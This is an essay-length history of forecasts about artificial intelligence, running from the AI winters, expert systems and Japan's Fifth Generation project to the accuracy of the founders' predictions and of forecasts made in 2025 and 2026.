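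These events are why people usually speak of a first AI winter. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates it from 1974 to 1980. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes "a dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because promising applications kept overall funding up. Haigh thinks there was no winter in the 1970s. He found that the AI group within the main American computing society had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. McCorduck had reported in 1979 that the field had grown from ten pioneers at Dartmouth to nearly 1,000 registrants at its 1977 conference.

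Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Membership shows how many people were interested, and it can rise while the leading laboratories lose funding. The people in those laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs and give interviews, so their troubles have strongly influenced the history. Britain had a full winter, in which both funding and confidence fell, but the case for one in the United States in the 1970s is weak.

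Even so, confidence in general intelligence seems to have fallen. In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck reports the recollections of Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel supercomputers. Hillis visited the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974, the year the winter supposedly began, and found AI in a state of "explosive growth". By the time he began graduate work there, later in the decade, he thought the problems seemed harder. The powerful new methods researchers had invented did not seem to work on larger, more complicated problems. Hillis's account is a single recollection of one laboratory, but it matches the pattern Dreyfus had described.

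SHRDLU, the laboratory's most famous program and the subject of Terry Winograd's 1971 thesis, is a good example. It answered typed questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table and moved them on request. It could also work out what a pronoun referred to and ask about an ambiguous command. Researchers hoped that its techniques would lead to a general understanding of language, but they did not. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the published dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

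### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

Many researchers concluded that their programs had lacked knowledge rather than reasoning power. Edward Feigenbaum, McCorduck's friend and former employer, built his career on this idea. His "knowledge engineers" made expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. They interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. They then traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that had produced it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum said a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgement.

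Businesses found this attractive. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh describes XCON, a system that turned orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers into manufacturing specifications. It started with 480 rules. The company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. DARPA returned in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle.

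The enthusiasm of these years differed from that of the 1950s. Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about selling narrow programs, and several senior researchers said at the time that the technology was old and the publicity overdone. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript of a panel on the danger this posed, held at the American AI association's annual meeting in 1984. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, asked the audience to imagine that within five years the autonomous vehicles had failed, Japan had given up, the start-ups had closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

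His colleague Roger Schank expected the trouble to start in large companies. They were setting up AI groups whose members had often done little more than read a book on the subject, and he predicted that company presidents would complain to the government when the groups produced nothing. Schank also admitted that ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He had not done it, and now thought that he might not manage it in fifty.

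Even the people who had come to the meeting to warn against excessive expectations were too optimistic about what would follow. McDermott said he did not think his scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, and Ron Ohlander of DARPA said government funding would probably continue. Yet much of what McDermott described had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA dropped its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed the same year. Companies discovered that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. Digital alone had 59 technical staff looking after its systems in 1989, and few other firms could afford that.

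In the afterword to the 2004 edition, McCorduck wrote that AI "was swept up in a notorious publicity and commercial frenzy" during the boom. That wording is too passive, since it presents the frenzy as something that happened to AI when she had helped to create it. On her web page for the edition, she denied that the field had failed. She said researchers had often dropped good ideas because the technology of the day could not support them, and a later generation had taken them up again once the technology could. The next decade showed that this was a fair account of neural networks.

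### *The Fifth Generation*

In 1983 she and Feigenbaum published *The Fifth Generation*, about a ten-year project organised by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The Japanese planned to combine a programming language suited to logic with computers that carried out many steps at once, so that the machines could quickly draw inferences from large stores of knowledge. According to the book's jacket, the machines would "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments, and even understand the written and spoken word". The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* reported that a team of 40 researchers would introduce them in about ten years if all went to schedule.

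Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued in the book that the United States had to respond. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a 1984 newspaper review, reported that success could easily make Japan the world's dominant industrial power, and that the two wanted an American effort on the scale of the space programme. They also wrote that the smart weapons of 1982 would look like "wind-up toys" beside what would be possible in a decade. Without giving dates, they described robots that would listen to old people's stories, mechanical doctors, and a newspaper that would learn its owner's interests from what he or she read, as online news feeds now commonly do.

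Weizenbaum revived the old dispute about the 1958 paper in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books. He cited Simon and Newell's claim that machines could already think as an example of AI enthusiasts' earlier boasts, and called their hope of matching the whole range of the human mind "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". His own forecast for the next ten years was that the Japanese would build some remarkable hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs", and that they had very little chance of anything like full success.

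Most of Weizenbaum's review was about other things. He objected to a world in which people would deal with machines to avoid one another, and to the military purposes behind the research. He also complained that the book gave no reference for its claim that the mathematician John von Neumann had written a long argument against machine intelligence, and named none of its opponents. In her memoir, McCorduck writes that Weizenbaum believed AI could be done but thought its potential evil outweighed any good. That fits his moral objections but leaves out the technical doubts he had expressed about her earlier book.

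Weizenbaum's forecast was more accurate. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s with working parallel computers and software, but without machines that could understand speech or make judgements as the jacket had described. A follow-on project then wrote a program to translate the software to run on ordinary Unix computers, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a chapter in an online history. The special hardware had been central to the plan, but its users now needed a way to run the software without it.

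The alarm over Japan was, however, very effective at raising money. Haigh calls Feigenbaum's campaign "hugely successful", and Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. Berliner remembered Simon defending his predictions by saying that they galvanised the field. The same could be said of *The Fifth Generation*, but Feigenbaum also had a financial reason to want that effect, because he had co-founded companies that sold AI software.

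### The desert race

By 2004 McCorduck was more careful. Asked on her web page whether she was an AI optimist, she replied that on the whole she was, but that significant AI would come "not in a rush", and later than observers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil believed. She described researchers' fifty-year goal of building a team of robots that could beat the human world champions at soccer.

She based her caution on a race for driverless vehicles that DARPA had held in the desert that March. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, stopped after just over 7 miles, and some vehicles never started. She wrote on the web page that the course was 30 miles long, but it was 142, the figure she gave in her memoir. When she went on a San Francisco radio programme to promote the new edition, the first caller was Dreyfus, who gleefully offered the result as proof of what machines could never do. She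 answered that science was often incremental, and that the best car might go ten miles the next year and fifteen some time later.

In 2005 several cars finished a course of about 130 miles, led by one from Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford. Dreyfus had been wrong, and McCorduck's figure of ten miles was far too low. She had meant it as an illustration, and a race through open desert does not show how soon cars could drive themselves in city traffic. Still, she had expected too much when she wrote during the boom in 1983 and too little in 2004, just after a very public failure.

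## How reliable the record of early forecasts is

Writers who cite the founders' failed predictions usually conclude that AI advances arrive later than forecast. McCorduck's own forecasts don't fit this conclusion well, since she predicted one development too early and another too late. The conclusion also depends on assuming that the founders were quoted accurately and are understood correctly today, that they spoke for their field, and that later forecasters make the same mistake.

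### The *Life* article

The boldest forecast attributed to any of the founders appeared in *Life* in November 1970, in Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", about a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach added that many of the other researchers he checked with thought the timetable a little wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years.

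McCorduck discusses the article in *Machines Who Think*, the 2004 edition of which Muehlhauser quotes in his review for Coefficient Giving. McCorduck reports that AI researchers felt they had been the victims of "outright lies", and that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotations. She also quotes Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complaining of "direct quotes that were imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach had described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said his group was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything.

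Some of Darrach's mistakes are easy to check. He got the name of the robot, Shakey, wrong and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He also claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, but Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, wrote that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

All this makes Darrach an unreliable source, but it does not prove that he invented Minsky's forecast. Raphael was complaining about what happened in California, and Minsky worked at MIT. The rebuttal might show what Minsky objected to, but Muehlhauser had not seen it and asked whether anyone still had a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that the quotation was "made up" and that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981,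 or of McCarthy offering anything like it before 1977. Minsky may have remembered correctly, but Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, warn that people unconsciously edit their memories of failed predictions, and they advise relying on what a forecaster wrote at the time.

In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The forecast of three to eight years that *Life* attributed to him in 1970 would have been a large change of mind, so it was probably not his considered view. He may have been joking or talking about something narrower, or he may never have said it. The quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed forecast, although Armstrong and colleagues cite Darrach in their opening paragraph as an example of someone claiming that AI was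 imminent.

Leaving it out does little to improve the forecasting record of the founders' generation. Minsky predicted in 1967, in print under his own name, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and it was not. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, but that was also too early.

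### "Any work that a man can do"

Writers agree that Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do", but they date the forecast differently. McCorduck gives 1965 and Muehlhauser gives 1960. Simon wrote the sentence in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, and reprinted the essay in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The forecast's deadline was therefore 1980, although counting from the reprint would make it 1985. A list that included both dates would count the same mistake twice.

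The sentence comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide work. Simon thought comparative advantage would decide this. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping an hour as a person but only twice as much gardening. If machines are scarce, an employer gains most by using them for bookkeeping and leaving the gardening to people, even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. He thought people would be only "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work.

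Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI. That seems too generous, because people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that are better at everything. Simon himself separated what machines could do from their economic effects, starting one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". The context shows that he expected a modest effect on employment, but it does not weaken his claim about the machines' abilities. At most, he may have meant that engineers could build a machine for each kind of work, rather than one machine with general intelligence. The forecast failed on that reading too, because most adults can drive and DARPA's self-driving vehicle had still not succeeded by 1987.

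In *Herbert Simon*, McCorduck called Simon's forecast a "flat 1965 assertion", counted it among his "farfetched stuff", and wrote that it had not come true "in twenty years; not in fifty". She was right about that, but her paraphrase is easier to ridicule than what Simon wrote. In her version, every job a person could do would actually "be done by a machine", whereas Simon had listed jobs that he expected people to keep.

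The proposal for the Dartmouth conference was also less bold than its reputation suggests. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wrote in 1955 that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on one or more of several tasks, including using language, forming abstractions and solving problems then reserved for humans. Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions "very wrong" because all these tasks were still unfinished in 2014. But the organisers had promised only progress on at least one of them, and the Logic Theorist, which was working by the summer of the conference, arguably provided it. McCarthy had evidently hoped for more than he wrote, since he said in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

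### Who made forecasts and who kept quiet

In 1972 Donald Michie, who had joined McCarthy in the chess bet against Levy, asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser's review, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (figures are rounded). The next survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was from 2005.

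Most of these respondents were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives their median answer as fifty years, longer than in almost every later survey. She counts sixty-three respondents, so perhaps a few of the sixty-seven skipped the question. The answer options were also widely spaced, so someone who thought thirty-five years most likely may have had to choose fifty.

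When Grace was writing, nearly three-quarters of the answers could still have turned out right. When the fifty years ran out in 2022, few people thought computers had the general intelligence of an adult, so about 59% of the respondents had expected it too early. The survey shows that the founders' twenty-year forecasts were not typical of the field in 1972, but it does not rule out a tendency toward overoptimism in the field.

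The survey also cannot show what researchers thought in 1957, because by 1972 they had seen the deadline for the four predictions pass. No survey exists for the earlier years, and most early publications on AI include no forecast. Some prominent people were doubtful. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually be able to read, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

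Historians remember Simon's forecasts better than Pierce's reply, which distorts the record. People who expect something dramatic soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect little for decades, and journalists and critics have more reason to quote them. For example, about eighteen of the sixty-seven scientists Michie surveyed expected human-level AI within twenty years. If only those eighteen had published their views, a later reader would think the whole field had agreed and been wrong.

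Collections of old forecasts have this problem and others. Muehlhauser sorted sixty-five published forecasts of human-level AI by source. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and twenty-three from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The other nineteen came from elsewhere (Muehlhauser gives twenty-nine, but that doesn't fit his total). Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had assembled the original collection. One of MIRI's founders belonged to the 1990s group, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with different social connections might have found quite different forecasts.

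Armstrong and colleagues also worked from material that MIRI had gathered, so their results are not independent evidence. Of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 gave a date for AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed all showed the same tendency. This supports the old complaint that AI is always twenty years away. But Michie's respondents, who were not selected for having published a forecast, did not answer that way. Armstrong and colleagues mention the contrast in a footnote, as a single piece of evidence that experts who publish forecasts may differ from the rest of their field.

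Grace found only eleven predictions from the founders' period (before 1980) in the MIRI collection, apart from Michie's survey, which was included twice by mistake. Eleven forecasts, many by people who knew one another, are enough to show that several leading researchers were badly wrong, but too few to estimate how wrong AI researchers generally are.

### Whether later forecasts run early too

A forecaster can be right about where a technology is heading but wrong about when it will get there. In the mid-1970s, Newell made a forecast of direction when he told McCorduck that machines would keep getting smarter until there was little left for people to do. This contradicts the lasting division of labour that Simon had described in 1960. Machines have kept getting smarter, going from losing at chess to a ten-year-old to proving the Riemann hypothesis, but there is still plenty for people to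 do. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, roughly four times the level at the time.

Newell gave no date, so nobody can say that he was too early. McCorduck also quoted the remark in 2019, when she knew how well it had held up, and she might have left it out of the memoir if it had held up poorly. Still, it shows that a founder could keep his view of where the field was heading after forecasts had missed their dates.

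Some forecasts from the 2020s expected AI progress too late rather than too early. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 participants, including specialists in the subjects covered and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. By September 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

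Three other questions concerned scores on tests of mathematics, general academic knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. On average across all four questions, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. Four questions are not many, and all of them depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the errors were hardly independent. But the participants were too optimistic about at least one other technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

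A survey of 421 people taken around the start of 2025 found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
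| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents were enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their forecasts were too high on software and public concern, as a critic might reasonably have expected, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. However, Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, at the top of the growth rates many of them were using, would have produced only $19.2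 billion.

Forecasts made in 2026 have also tended to expect progress later than it came. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January, her median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at 24-hour tasks, up from about five hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts "much too conservative". Her judgment was early, since 12 hours was only half of what she had forecast for the end of the year and the uncertainty on the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

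Tetlock and Karger's panel answered a similar question that spring, using a stricter standard of 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In under three weeks, the best result had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by December.

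The forecast covering the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, is harder to score. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave AI about a 20% chance of solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to, by 2030, and Tetlock and Karger report a figure of 60% for 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. A 20% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, though this one happened years before the 2030 deadline.

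But the proof does not count yet. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. He gave a 2% probability for 2027, mainly because of this wait, and 40% for 2030. His 2% forecast will almost certainly score well, even though the mathematics was finished before 2027 began.

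Some recent forecasters have still been too early. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a development that the scenario expects to take a year would take sixteen months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too early. Developments that the company heads promised in six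 months usually took between six and eighteen.

Like the founders, the company heads run the research and need other people to believe in it. Their error is much smaller, but they were also forecasting over a much shorter period. Armstrong and colleagues point out that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting next year's test scores finds out within about a year, whereas Simon had to wait decades. Accuracy over a few years also doesn't seem to show whom to trust about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on the questions it could check and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI could outperform skilled professionals in all non-physical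 work, and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. The same experts' low forecasts for software tasks are weak evidence that 2050 is too late.
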